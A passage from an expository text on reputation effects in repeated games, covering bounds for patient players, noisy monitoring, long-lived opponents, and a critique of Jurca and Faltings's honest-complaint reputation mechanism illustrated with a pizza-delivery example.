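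When buyers see only results, the same buyer must have given a good result a probability of at most 1/2, although the true probability is 2/3. These probabilities are much closer together, so the error is only about 0.057 per round, and the error budget now covers about 81 such rounds on average. Each round has a weight of at most 1 − δ in the seller's payoff, so he is guaranteed at least 2 × [1 − 81(1 − δ)]. This is about 1.84 when δ = 0.999, but only about 0.37 when δ = 0.99, which does not help him.

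Noise therefore makes a reputation much slower to build, but also more valuable compared with having none. Mailath and Samuelson point out that with these probabilities, if buyers are certain of the seller's type, the only sequential equilibrium outcome is low effort in every round, however patient he is. His payoff would then be 1. When buyers can see his effort, a patient seller can get 2 in some equilibria even if they are certain of his type.

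The noisy version also covers commitment types who randomise, because a single action is then only weak evidence of how often the type takes it. Buyers would still choose the customised product from a seller known to make a high effort two-thirds of the time, and he would average 2⅓. Convincing them takes longer, because two-thirds is close to the one-half at which they would switch to the standard product. Even if they can see his effort, the bound on the average number of unconvinced rounds is about 81, compared with six for a seller who always makes a high effort. If buyers think a wide range of mixtures is possible, including some just above one-half, a sufficiently patient seller is guaranteed an average payoff of nearly 2.5.

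### Buyers who stay away

In the cases so far, the buyers have always seen something that depends on the seller's effort. Levine and Fudenberg warned that the theorem needs changing when the two sides move in turn, because opponents may then be unable to tell some of the player's strategies apart.

The purchase game, which Mailath and Samuelson take from the 1989 paper, is the simplest example. The buyer first decides whether to buy, and the seller can choose his effort only if she does.

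| What happens | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| She buys and he makes a high effort | 1 | 1 |
| She buys and he makes a low effort | 2 | −1 |

The seller would like to commit to high effort, which would bring in every buyer and earn him 1 each time. Suppose buyers think there is a 0.01 probability that he is committed to high effort, and expect a normal seller to make a low effort. The first buyer would then lose 0.98 on average by buying, so she doesn't buy. The second buyer sees that nothing was sold, but this would have happened with either type of seller, so she still thinks the probability is 0.01 and doesn't buy either. The same is true of every later buyer. The seller earns nothing, however patient he is, because he never gets a chance to surprise a buyer with high effort.

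This is a Nash equilibrium, and there is also a sequential equilibrium in which the seller gets 0. The counting lemma still holds, since it limits the number of surprises and here there are none. But having few surprises doesn't guarantee the seller a high payoff, because a buyer who stays away may be quite wrong about how he would treat her and sees nothing that corrects the mistake.

Players also move in turn in the chain-store game, yet reputation is effective there. An entrant who stays out learns nothing about the monopolist, but staying out is what the monopolist wants. In the purchase game, a buyer who doesn't buy also learns nothing, and this is the outcome that hurts the seller most. The pizza seller has the same difficulty, since a buyer who eats at the restaurant never finds out whether his courier would have been prompt. A buyer known for complaining doesn't have this problem,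 because she wants the seller to avoid the one action that would test whether she complains.

*Trust and Betrayals* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about a game in which one side first decides whether to trust the other. The standard results show only that the patient player's payoff is between the minimax payoff of 0 and the Stackelberg payoff. Reputation can let the player earn more than would be possible without doubt about types, but it can't rule out the bad equilibria.

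The bound also assumes that the player can survive the rounds in which opponents are unconvinced, which might not hold if the relationship can end early. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) gives the example of a central bank that a successful attack on its currency could topple. If play is likely to stop before opponents are convinced, the player may never reach the profitable rounds that follow, and the early rounds are no longer a negligible share of the total.

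### Why reputations fade

The bound applies to the seller's average payoff, as expected on the first day. When buyers see only noisy results, a seller who can secure an average of nearly 2 can still be earning far less than that after many years.

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) study a seller who is either normal or committed to one action. They assume that every result is possible after every action, and that buyers could eventually identify any fixed action from how often each result occurs. They also assume that buyers have a single best reply to the committed action, and that a normal seller facing that reply in a single round would prefer a different action. High effort in the product-choice game is one such committed action. They prove that in any Nash equilibrium, a normal seller's reputation tends to zero with probability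 1.

The proof that a normal seller's reputation eventually disappears is by contradiction. Suppose there were some chance that it stayed above zero forever. Buyers would then be unable to tell the two types apart even after countless results, so they would have to expect a normal seller to make a high effort too. They would choose the customised product, and after so much evidence one bad result would hardly change their minds. The seller would eventually realise this and make a low effort, since he would gain 1 today and lose almost nothing later. But then the buyers' expectation of high effort would be wrong.

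The normal seller keeps cheating a little. Each lapse barely changes what buyers believe, but the lapses never stop, and together they reveal his type. When buyers can see his effort, a single lapse exposes him, so the equilibrium with high effort in every round can last for ever. But if the committed type randomises, even visible actions are only noisy evidence of the seller's type, and Cripps and colleagues show that his reputation fades in that case too.

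Behaviour changes with beliefs, and play eventually approaches an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows that the seller is normal. In the noisy product-choice game, that means low effort and standard products. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which a very patient seller's expected payoff at the start is above 1.75, yet play almost certainly reaches this outcome and never leaves it.

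The two theorems are consistent because they take limits in a different order. Fudenberg and Levine fix the prior and then make the seller patient enough for that prior. Cripps and colleagues fix his patience and let time pass, and eventually his reputation is too low for the bound to guarantee him much at that level of patience. In the example with noisy results and δ = 0.99, a seller who starts with a reputation of 0.5 is guaranteed about 1.76. Once his reputation falls below about 0.06, the same formula guarantees him no more than 1. A run of lucky results can lift his reputation back above that level, but this becomes less likely over time.

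Discounting explains how he can still do well overall. With δ = 0.99, the first 300 rounds make up about 95% of his total payoff, so a collapse in round 2,000 barely reduces that total as valued at the start, though it matters a good deal to the buyers in that round. Cripps and colleagues also point out that an outside observer often doesn't know how old a relationship is, and so can't assume it is in its early rounds.

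Public news of the kind in Dilmé and Kolb's model can also wear away a reputation. Mailath and Samuelson add such news to the product-choice game, with buyers who see the seller's effort. If each piece of news points to the right type 60% of the time, a very patient seller is still guaranteed a payoff of nearly 1.77. At 70% this falls to about 1.02, and at 80% the bound is too low to be useful. Weak news leaves him some protection because high effort surprises buyers more once the news has convinced them that he is normal. Dilmé and Kolb find the exact condition for full deterrence to survive in long versions of their chain-store game, which is that the news must take long enough, after discounting, to push a normal monopolist's reputation below a critical level.

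### Keeping the doubt alive

People seem to care about the reputations of firms that have traded for decades. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing uncertainty about types.

The seller's type may occasionally change, for example when a shop gets a new owner. Wolitzky reports a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson for a seller whose type has a small probability ρ of being redrawn in each round. At any later date, his guarantee is the one he would have had at the start with a prior of ρμ. If μ is 0.01 and ρ is 0.001, his guarantee is always at least that of a new seller whom buyers think is committed with probability one in 100,000. In the noisy example with δ = 0.999, that guarantee is still about 1.59.

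Short memories can have a similar effect, though the result is worse for buyers. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, which Wolitzky also describes, buyers see only a limited number of past rounds. Their trust grows slowly after each betrayal, and the seller exploits them again as soon as the last betrayal has dropped out of the record. This cycle keeps repeating, so the seller's reputation never disappears permanently.

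Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, identify competition between long-lived players as another thing that can sustain a reputation. In their model, short-lived voters can replace a politician whose record disappoints them, and they suggest the model also fits patients choosing a doctor. Some politicians always make an effort, and the rest do so only if it pays. If conditions are too poor to make the rest work hard all the time, voters in every equilibrium eventually settle on a politician who always makes an effort, and keep that politician for good. If conditions are better, everyone works hard from the start in some equilibria, but in others shirkers keep returning to office.

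## Why a long-lived opponent may keep testing

Fudenberg and Levine's bound assumes that each buyer trades only once and so gives the best reply to the effort she expects. A regular customer also cares about her later orders, so she may reply differently.

A long-lived buyer may test the seller by accepting a loss today to find out whether he is less tough than he seems. In the chain-store game, a rival that keeps entering loses money in every price war, but if the monopolist gives in, the rival profits from then on. The buyer may also forgo her best short-run reply because she fears it will provoke punishment later.

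The limit on surprises still applies, since it depends only on Bayes' rule. If the player who wants a reputation (the builder) always takes the same action, a long-lived opponent comes to expect it, just as one-time buyers do. But she may still be unsure of his type. Mailath and Samuelson point out that this uncertainty now matters, because types that have behaved alike so far may react differently if she changes her behaviour.

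### A punishment that never happens

Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the problem with the following game. The builder chooses T or B, and the opponent chooses L, C or R. The builder's payoff comes first in each cell, and z is a number from 0 up to 8.

| | Builder plays T | Builder plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays L | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Opponent plays C | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Opponent plays R | −z, 9 | 1, 0 |

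The builder would like to commit to T. The opponent's best reply is L, which gives each of them 10, so their interests don't conflict. The opponent thinks the builder is normal with probability 0.8, committed to T with probability 0.1, and an enforcer with probability 0.1. An enforcer plays T as long as she alternates between L and R, and switches to B for good if she ever breaks the pattern.

In one equilibrium she does alternate, and all three types play T in every round. Her payoff alternates between 10 and 9, for an average of 9.5. The normal builder averages (10 − z)/2. If z is 7, he averages 1.5, far below the 10 he would get if she always played L. This is barely above 1, the most he could get if she always played C.

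Suppose she played L when the pattern called for R. She would get 10 instead of 9 in that round. The normal and committed types would keep playing T, so against them she could get 10 in every later round too. But with probability 0.1 she is facing the enforcer, who would respond with B, against which she can get at most 1. Her long-run average would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, which is less than the 9.5 she averages by following the pattern. She therefore keeps to the pattern if her discount factor is above about 0.65.

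The builder can't reassure her by playing T, because all three types play T while she alternates. Playing B would show that he is normal, but they would then settle on B and C and get 1 each from then on. With z = 7, he prefers to put up with her alternating if his own discount factor is above 8/9. Further patience doesn't help him, because her doubt never shrinks.

Reputation can fail without the enforcer, odd as that type is. Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, where the builder is either normal or, with a one-in-a-thousand chance, committed to one action. If the opponent gives her best reply to that action, both players get 2. In their equilibrium the builder always takes the committed action, but the opponent gives her best reply only when a public coin toss comes up a certain way, so both average 1.

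If she gives the best reply at the wrong time, a punishment phase begins. With a discount factor of 0.99, this phase lasts up to 91 rounds, and in each round she expects the builder to abandon the committed action with probability 6%. If he abandons it in a round when she has again given the best reply, play moves to an equilibrium in which her average payoff is −2/3. The construction works whenever both discount factors are at least 0.99 and the builder's is no lower than hers, so even a builder far more patient than she is may get only half his commitment payoff.

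### When the opponent has nothing to lose

Threats like these work because the opponent could do worse. If she is already at her minimax payoff, nobody can punish her further. Schmidt (1993) bases a theorem on this observation in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*. A game has conflicting interests if the strategy the builder would most like to commit to holds the opponent to her minimax payoff, even when she plays her best response.

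Suppose the game has conflicting interests, the opponent gives positive probability μ to the type who always plays that strategy, and her discount factor, δ₂, is fixed at any level below 1. Then a normal builder whose own discount factor, δ₁, is close enough to 1 gets at least nearly his commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types she considers possible.

The proof limits the number of tests. If the builder sticks to the committed action, a test gives the opponent less than her minimax payoff, which the best reply would have given her. In equilibrium she never expects less than that payoff overall, so she must expect to make up the loss, and she can do so only if the builder departs from the committed action. Because she discounts the future, a distant departure is worth too little. So if she tests, then in at least one of the next M rounds, counting the round of the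 test, she gives a departure a probability of at least η.

If the builder never departs, every such round is a surprise, and the counting lemma allows at most ln μ / ln(1 − η) of them. One surprise can account for no more than M tests, so the number of tests is at most

k = M × ln μ / ln(1 − η).

The working-paper version, Schmidt (1992), gives an explicit value for η:

η = (1 − δ₂)²r − δ₂ᴹ(1 − δ₂).

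The ratio r is the opponent's loss from a failed test divided by the gap between her best possible payoff and her payoff from a failed test. Any M large enough to make η positive works. The builder's guarantee then follows from the same formula as with one-time buyers, with k as the number of bad rounds and δ₁ as the discount factor.

The chain-store game with a single long-lived rival shows how large k can be. In this example, b is 1/2, so r is also 1/2. The prior is 0.01, and a is 2, so the monopolist's commitment payoff is 2. The table uses the M that gives the lowest limit.

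| Rival's discount factor | Most tests | Discount factor that guarantees the monopolist 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | about 180 | 0.99983 |
| 0.9 | about 50,000 | 0.9999994 |

These limits are loose because they have to cover every equilibrium and every set of types, but they show why the builder must be much more patient than its rival. A patient rival will wait a long time for a small chance that the builder gives in, and the builder has to regard that whole period as short. As δ₂ approaches 1, δ₁ has to approach 1 so much faster that in the limit the builder is infinitely more patient. Schmidt reports that if the two grow patient at comparable rates, the builder can earn well below its commitment payoff even when interests conflict.

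To make sense of such a gap in patience, Celentani and colleagues suggest imagining one player who faces many identical opponents in rotation, each of whom sees everything that happens. For example, a pizza seller with a thousand regulars makes his next sale within minutes, while any one regular may not order again for a month.

Schmidt's theorem also holds when the opponent's type is uncertain, provided she is very likely to be normal. If each side wants to commit to holding the other to the minimax payoff, they can't both succeed. A side has the advantage if it is sufficiently more patient than the other, or sufficiently more likely to be the committed type.

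### Which games qualify

The chain-store game has conflicting interests because a rival facing certain war stays out and gets 0, its minimax payoff. The prisoners' dilemma also qualifies, but the theorem doesn't help there because the builder's best fixed action is to defect, which earns him only the minimax payoff he could get anyway. The product-choice game doesn't qualify because a buyer facing high effort gets 3, which is more than her minimax payoff of 1.

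In the pizza trade, the greedy seller leaves the buyer barely above her minimax payoff of 0.8, so his plan comes as close to meeting the condition as it can while she still orders. The honest buyer leaves the seller 0.19, which is above his minimax payoff of 0, so her plan fails the condition and any guarantee for her needs a different argument.

Schmidt shows that the condition can't simply be dropped. In any game without conflicting interests where the commitment payoff is above the builder's minimax payoff, adding certain unusual types with a small total probability allows a sequential equilibrium in which a normal builder gets clearly less than his commitment payoff, however patient he is.

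The player building a reputation may still have some protection. Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas, in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, derive a lower payoff guarantee that holds for any fixed action to which he might be committed. The same reasoning limits how often the opponent will choose a reply that gives her less than her minimax payoff, but not how often she will choose something other than her best reply.

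Mailath and Samuelson apply this to a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. Each gets 3 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's and 0 if they go separately. Each player's minimax payoff is 3/4. If the builder always goes to his favourite, the opponent gets that much only if she joins him at least three-quarters of the time, so a patient builder can count on nearly 9/4. This is less than his commitment payoff of 3 but well above his minimax payoff.

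The pizza buyer can use a similar argument. If a negative report costs the seller more than the price of a pizza, he takes a net loss each time he cheats an honest buyer, which limits how often he will try it.

### Equally patient players

If builder and opponent are equally patient, a reputation can be nearly worthless even when they want the same thing. Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, prove that the opponent can hold the builder close to his minimax payoff when both are patient and the builder is initially unlikely to be committed. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 5*, works through their construction for a game in which the committed type always plays T, and both players get 1 if the builder plays T and the opponent plays L, and 0 otherwise.

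For the first N rounds the opponent plays R, so both players get 0. The normal builder usually plays T, but in each round there is a small chance that he gives up and plays B. If he plays T in all N rounds, he keeps playing T and the opponent switches to L for good. If he gives up earlier, later play gives him exactly the same payoff as holding out would have, so he is willing to randomise. But if the opponent plays L in the round in which he gives up, both get 0 forever.

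With m rounds of waiting left, R is worth δᵐ to her. If p is the probability that he plays T, then L is worth p(1 − δ + δᵐ). She therefore keeps playing R as long as

p ≤ δᵐ / (1 − δ + δᵐ).

With δ = 0.99 and N = 160, the highest p that satisfies this condition is 0.95 in the first round and 0.99 in the last, so each T raises the builder's reputation by only 5% at first and 1% at the end. His reputation starts at 0.01 and takes all 160 rounds to reach about 0.5. Those rounds carry 80% of the weight in his total payoff, so he gets 0.2 instead of 1.

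More patience doesn't help him if both players become more patient. With δ = 0.999, the wait can last about 1,600 rounds, and he still gets 0.2. As δ approaches 1, his payoff in this construction can fall to about 1/(1 + ln(1/μ)), which is 0.18 for a prior of μ = 0.01 and 0.13 for μ = 0.001.

Pei points out that the result no longer holds if there is also a committed type who randomises over all his actions, or if the players can renegotiate. Renegotiation matters because the punishment hurts both players, so they would gain by agreeing to drop it.

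Chan (2000), in *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games*, shows that reputation effects generally fail. The opponent tries to screen out the normal type by making imitation unprofitable, and the screening can last so long that imitation isn't worthwhile. Outside two classes of games, if the players are equally patient and the prior probability of the imitated type is small enough, a normal reputation builder may get any payoff that the folk theorem allows. Chan's folk theorem holds even when both players have a little private information.

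The product-choice game belongs to neither class. A patient seller who could count on a payoff of nearly 2 from a series of one-time buyers may therefore get little more than 1 from a single, equally patient regular buyer.

### Where equal patience is enough

The first exception covers games in which the committed action is the builder's best choice in any single round, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's best reply to it gives the builder his highest possible payoff. Pei explains that the slow screening collapses here because the builder would have to be willing to give up the committed action in the last round of screening. He never would, because that action is better for him today and leads to the best possible future. Since there can be no last round of screening, there can be no earlier round either.

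In the other class, called strictly conflicting interests, the opponent's best reply to the committed action gives her only her minimax payoff and gives the builder the most he can get without pushing her below it. The chain-store game is an example. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005) prove in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* that in such games a normal builder's payoff approaches this maximum in every Nash equilibrium as the shared discount factor approaches 1, provided that types other than the normal and committed ones are unlikely.

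Their version of the chain-store game gives the monopolist 2 and the rival 0 when the rival stays out. If the rival enters, each gets 1 if the monopolist shares the market, while the monopolist gets 0 and the rival −1 if the monopolist fights. If the monopolist fights in the last round in which the rival tests, it earns 0 in that round and 2 in every later one, so its average payoff per round is 2δ, where δ is the discount factor. It will share the market only if sharing is worth at least as much. When δ is close to 1, this requires that it also earn nearly 2 per round after sharing.

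In the chain-store game, the rival gains almost nothing in the periods after a successful test, and its total gain is at most 2(1 − δ). A failed test costs it 1 − δ. The rival therefore enters only if the chance of the monopolist giving in is at least one in three, however patient they both are. In the game that Thomas and Cripps study, a chance of roughly 1 − δ is enough, because an opponent who stops testing at the wrong moment loses all her future gains. Reputation therefore grows quickly in the chain-store game, and the number of tests doesn't increase with patience.

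The proviso about other types matters because the opponent may think she is probably facing a type who will reward her well for withholding the best reply during the first 69 rounds. At δ = 0.99 those rounds carry half the total weight, so a normal builder could lose a good deal while the opponent waits for the reward. The result also requires that only the builder's type be in doubt, which makes up for the players being equally patient.

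The order of moves can also restore the value of a reputation. *Reputation with Long Run Players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2008) studies equally patient players who move in turn within each round and see every move. Suppose the builder in the T-and-L game chooses after seeing the opponent's choice. Once she has played L, he can play T, which gives him 1 and improves his reputation, or punish her with B, which gives him nothing now and reveals that he is normal. He would rather play T, so she has no reason to fear playing L. When moves are simultaneous, he may play B before he learns that she has played L.

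Atakan and Ekmekci prove that the builder gets nearly his highest possible payoff in every perfect equilibrium if interests strictly conflict, or if his best outcome leaves the opponent with more than her minimax payoff. As before, both players must be patient and other committed types must be unlikely. These conditions exclude the purchase game, where the seller would do best by cheating just often enough to leave the buyer with nothing, which he can't do by committing to a single action. They also have a result for doubt on both sides, where play resembles a war of attrition.

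### How noise can help

In the earlier examples with noisy results, the seller's reputation grew more slowly because buyers saw his effort poorly. Noise can help the player building a reputation when it affects his view of his opponent. Celentani and colleagues assume that he sees her action imperfectly and that any signal can follow any action. He will then sometimes react as if she had misbehaved when she hadn't, so she sees his rewards and punishments without having to provoke them. She would therefore soon recognize an enforcer like the one above.

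The builder can now get a reputation for a whole pattern of rewards and punishments. If the opponent is patient and the builder is much more patient, he gets nearly the highest feasible payoff that leaves her at least her minimax payoff. In the paper's prisoners' dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Each intended action goes wrong with probability ε. The patient builder is guaranteed almost 3/2 − 2ε, or 1.4 if ε is 0.05. He could achieve this if she always cooperated while he alternated between cooperating and defecting. In the same game without noise, Schmidt's theorem guarantees him nothing above 0.

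The result requires the seller to be more patient when there is less noise, because the buyer then sees his punishments less often. It also requires her to give some probability to every committed type whose behaviour depends on a limited stretch of recent history. Mailath and Samuelson doubt that it is natural to assume such complicated types. Their doubt is reasonable, because a buyer can easily imagine a stubborn seller but is unlikely to have considered every possible schedule of punishments.

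In the table, a guarantee means the least a normal builder gets in equilibrium if the opponent gives the relevant committed type some probability.

| Who is long-lived | Patience | Interests | What the builder is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder only | Builder patient | Any, with simultaneous moves | Nearly his commitment payoff |
| Both | Builder far more patient | Conflicting | Nearly his commitment payoff |
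| Both | Builder far more patient | Not conflicting | A lower minimum, sometimes no more than his minimax payoff |
| Both, with the opponent's actions seen through noise | Both patient, builder far more so | Need not conflict | Nearly the most he can get without pushing her below her minimax payoff, if she allows for enough types |
| Both | Equal and high | Strictly conflicting | Nearly his highest possible payoff, if only his type is in doubt |
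| Both | Equal and high | Committed action is always best for him and leads to his highest payoff | Nearly his highest possible payoff |
| Both, moving in turn and seeing every move | Equal and high | Strictly conflicting, or his best outcome leaves her above her minimax payoff | Nearly his highest possible payoff, if only his type is in doubt |
| Both, moving simultaneously | Equal and high | All other cases | Nothing above his minimax payoff when the prior is small |

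## A buyer known for honest complaints, and the seller who tests her

The pizza buyer wants a reputation for reporting every cold pizza. None of the guarantees so far clearly covers her, because her plan leaves the seller more than his minimax payoff, the two are equally patient, and she can't see whether he made an effort. Jurca and Faltings nevertheless derive a limit on how many cold pizzas a seller will deliver to a buyer who reports each one. One step in their short proof needs an assumption they don't state.

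### The model behind the pizza example

The service costs p and is worth u to the buyer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A trustworthy alternative always works but costs more, p(1 + ρ). If the seller makes an effort, which costs him c, the service succeeds with probability α, and otherwise it always fails. He sees the result, then either delivers the service or refunds the buyer. If he delivers it, the buyer can file a negative report, which costs her a small fine ε and him a larger penalty ε̄.

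| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| She uses the alternative | u − p(1 + ρ) | 0 |
| He makes an effort and refunds failures | α(u − p) | αp − c |
| He makes an effort, never refunds, and she never complains | αu − p | p − c |
| He makes no effort, keeps the money, and she keeps quiet | −p | p |
| He makes no effort, keeps the money, and she complains | −p − ε | p − ε̄ |
| He makes no effort and refunds her | 0 | 0 |

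The pizza example has p = 1, u = 2, c = 0.8, α = 0.99, ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. Trade can benefit both sides if αp exceeds c and α(u − p) exceeds the buyer's payoff from the alternative.

An unlucky seller can escape the penalty by refunding her, and a buyer whose seller always does so never has to pay the fine.

The seller has many customers, but Jurca and Faltings treat his dealings with each one as a separate repeated game. The discount factor δ in each game depends on how often the buyer orders. If a day's delay multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.996, a buyer who orders about every thirteen days has a δ of 0.95. The same δ applies to the seller, however many other customers he has, because his next chance to gain from this buyer is also thirteen days away.

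### Why silence invites cheating

A single order breaks down because the buyer won't pay to complain. Repetition can restore the trade, but it doesn't necessarily make her complain.

Jurca and Faltings focus on Pareto-optimal equilibria, where neither party could do better in another equilibrium without the other doing worse. They argue that the buyer never complains in any of them, because replacing a complaint with silence and leaving later play unchanged would save her the fine. This argument overlooks that the seller would escape his penalty too, and so have less reason to behave. With very patient players, however, complaints must at least be rare, because the folk theorem then allows equilibria close to the best payoffs the trade can produce, and every complaint wastes money on both sides.

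A seller can take advantage of her silence. He delivers a cold pizza now and then, keeps the money, and lets her know that he will stop making an effort if she complains. She puts up with this as long as she does no worse on average than at the restaurant. Suppose a share γ of her orders arrive cold without a refund and the rest arrive hot. Her average payoff is then

(1 − γ)(u − p) − γp = u − p − γu.

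The restaurant gives her u − p − pρ, so she stays only if γ is at most pρ/u, which is 10% in the pizza trade. That 10% consists of the orders on which he skips the effort, about one in eleven, plus a few that are late by accident. Since she never complains, the operator records each of these pizzas as a success, and up to 10% of its reports may be false. The seller's penalty doesn't appear in the formula, and however harsh it is, it can't deter him while he expects her to keep quiet.

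### The last test

In this model the honest buyer also orders every time. As long as ε̄ is more than p, a normal buyer gains if the seller comes to expect the same behaviour from her.

Each cold pizza he delivers tests whether she will complain. If she keeps quiet, he learns that she is normal and that he can start cheating her regularly. If she complains, he incurs the penalty and has more reason to expect a complaint next time.

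Jurca and Faltings consider the moment when he is about to deliver a cold pizza for the last time. Let v be his payoff from cooperating, αp − c, and let V̄ be the most he can get in any equilibrium once he knows she is normal. In the example these are 0.19 and about 0.27. If he expects a complaint with probability π, delivering the cold pizza gives him at most

(1 − δ)(p − πε̄) + δ[πv + (1 − π)V̄].

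The first part is today's price minus the expected penalty. The second part covers the future. After a complaint he gives up testing and gets v, and after silence he gets at most V̄. If he refunds her instead, he gets nothing today, and Jurca and Faltings assume that he gets at least v in every later round, which is worth δv now. He therefore tests her only if

π ≤ π̄ = [δ(V̄ − v) + (1 − δ)p] / [δ(V̄ − v) + (1 − δ)ε̄].

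The counting lemma limits how often he can give a complaint a probability of π̄ or less and then receive one. The limit on the number of tests is

k_P = ln μ_B / ln π̄, rounded down.

An earlier test may be worth a slightly higher risk because it allows for later tests. But working backwards from the last test gives the same limit for the whole series.

With δ = 0.95 and a penalty of 2.5, π̄ is 0.129/0.204, or about 0.63. The table gives the limit for several priors. The third column is the average payoff a normal buyer gets by reporting every cold pizza if all the tests come at the start.

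| Prior μ_B | Most tests | Her payoff in the worst case | Highest share of false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.05% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.795 | 5.5% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.54 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.19 | 10% |

The last column comes from comparing her two options after a cold pizza. She keeps quiet only if she then expects at least as much as she would get by complaining and building a reputation. If the seller will test her only once, complaining costs her 0.01 and brings good service from then on. She will therefore stay silent only if he treats her almost perfectly afterwards, which means he can almost never cheat. Jurca and Faltings put the highest share of false reports in this case at 0.5%, but their own formula gives 0.05% with the fine of 0.01. If he may test her three times or more, she could lose so much by complaining in the worst case that the old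 limit of 10% is tighter.

The buyer can always get 0.8 at the restaurant, so the guarantee is useful to her only if the seller will test her at most once. At a prior of 0.2, a buyer who set out to build a reputation could, in the worst case, end up with 0.70. Jurca and Faltings stress that the bound is deliberately pessimistic and that many sellers would give in sooner. They also expect honest reporting to reinforce itself, because sellers who meet more honest buyers will give the next newcomer a higher prior.

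Doubling the seller's penalty to 5 cuts the limit at a prior of 0.2 from three tests to one. As the penalty falls towards the price, the limit grows without bound, because the seller then loses almost nothing from a failed test. Greater patience hurts the buyer. If δ is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the limit at the same prior rises from three tests to ten, because the gain from finding a buyer who keeps quiet lasts longer.

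### Buyers who complain about hot pizzas

A harsh penalty also gives more power to a buyer who wants to hurt the seller. Jurca and Faltings consider a malicious type whose private benefit from filing a negative report exceeds the fine, perhaps because she works for a rival.

A malicious buyer can do little damage if the only other types are normal and honest. Neither of those types would complain about a hot pizza, so her first false complaint shows the seller that she is malicious. He can't refuse her orders, but he can stop making an effort and refund her every time. The operator then doesn't ask for her report, she gains nothing by ordering, and she leaves. Each malicious buyer can therefore file only one false complaint, unless she can easily come back under a new name.

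A malicious buyer is harder to catch if some ordinary buyers complain by mistake. Suppose they do so on a share ν of orders. The seller's payoff from serving them well is then αp − c − νε̄, and he continues only while this is positive. In the pizza trade, αp − c is 0.19 and the penalty ε̄ is 2.5, so ν can be as high as 0.19/2.5, or 7.6%. A malicious buyer can pass for a careless one if she keeps her complaints below roughly that rate. With a penalty of 5, the seller tolerates mistaken complaints on only 3.8% of orders.

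Jurca and Faltings suggest reducing mistakes by improving the reporting forms or by asking buyers to report only bad service. The second approach makes an honest reputation harder to build, because the buyer has the trouble of filing a report on top of the fine.

Mistakes in the other direction hurt the buyer, since one forgotten complaint destroys her reputation. This is partly why the seller gets to own up first. Once he expects her to complain, he refunds every late pizza, so she no longer needs to remember to complain.

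### Is the seller safe if he refunds?

The limit k_P depends on the claim that a seller who refunds a cold pizza will get at least 0.19 in every later round. Jurca and Faltings give no argument for this, although their theorem is supposed to cover every equilibrium. The seller's minimax payoff is 0. If the buyer stopped buying from him after a refund, he would get 0 from then on.

Schmidt's theorem avoids this difficulty because an opponent who gives in can't be made worse off. Jurca and Faltings cite it in support of their approach, but the trade they model doesn't have the conflicting interests that the theorem requires.

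If a refund guarantees him only 0, the inequality for the last test becomes

π ≤ [δV̄ + (1 − δ)p] / [δ(V̄ − v) + (1 − δ)ε̄] ≈ 1.52.

Every probability is below 1.52, so this bound excludes nothing. He might deliver a cold pizza even if he were certain she would complain. He would lose 1.5 today, but if he then got 0.19 in every later round, his normalised payoff would be about 0.11, which is better than 0.

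This can happen in equilibrium. Suppose the prior is 0.2, for which the theorem allows at most three tests. The seller serves the buyer well for nineteen rounds, then delivers the twentieth pizza cold and keeps the money, and repeats this cycle forever. Both types of buyer order every time and report every cold pizza. If the seller ever refunds the twentieth pizza or delivers it hot, a normal buyer leaves for good. If the buyer departs from the pattern, the seller never makes an effort again.

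At the start of a cold round, the normal buyer's expected payoff is 0.83 if she follows this pattern, compared with 0.8 if she leaves. The seller's is 0.058 if he delivers a cold pizza and 0.046 if he delivers a hot one, which would keep her as a customer only if she was the honest type. Neither has a reason to deviate, so the pattern is a Nash equilibrium in which the seller never stops delivering cold pizzas.

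But this example depends on a threat that is not credible. Suppose the seller refunds the twentieth pizza. He expects a normal buyer to leave, so if she ordered again, he would conclude that she was the honest type and serve her well from then on. A normal buyer would therefore rather stay. Sequential equilibrium rules out this example, just as it rules out the monopolist's empty threat in the chain-store game. But Jurca and Faltings's proof doesn't use any such reasoning, and more elaborate threats might be credible.

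Their step is sound under the added assumption that a seller who makes an effort and refunds late pizzas can count on the buyer to keep ordering and not to complain about hot ones. He can then secure 0.19 a round whatever happened before. The honest type behaves like this by definition, so the assumption is about the normal buyer. If the seller can rely only on the honest type, a refund assures him of 0.19 multiplied by the buyer's current reputation. With the figures above, that is enough to limit the tests only if her reputation is higher than about 0.58.

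The assumption also closes a smaller gap. A seller who makes no effort and refunds every order never delivers a cold pizza, so k_P doesn't limit how often he does this, but the buyer gets no dinner and a payoff of 0. If he can always earn 0.19 by making an effort, he has no reason to do this once he has stopped testing her.

The conclusion may hold beyond the cases the proof covers. The buyer decides whether to complain after she has seen the pizza, and Atakan and Ekmekci's result for players who move in turn protects a patient builder whose best outcome leaves the opponent above the minimax payoff. The buyer meets that condition, since her best outcome leaves the seller 0.19. But the result also requires both players to see every move, and the buyer can't tell whether a late courier was delayed or never hurried. A later version in Jurca's (2007) doctoral thesis, *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms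 for Online Systems*, names the scheme CONFESS but doesn't settle the matter, because it repeats the theorem with the same proof. The bound on the seller's tests is therefore proved only if the buyer doesn't punish refunds.

### Where the seller's penalty comes from

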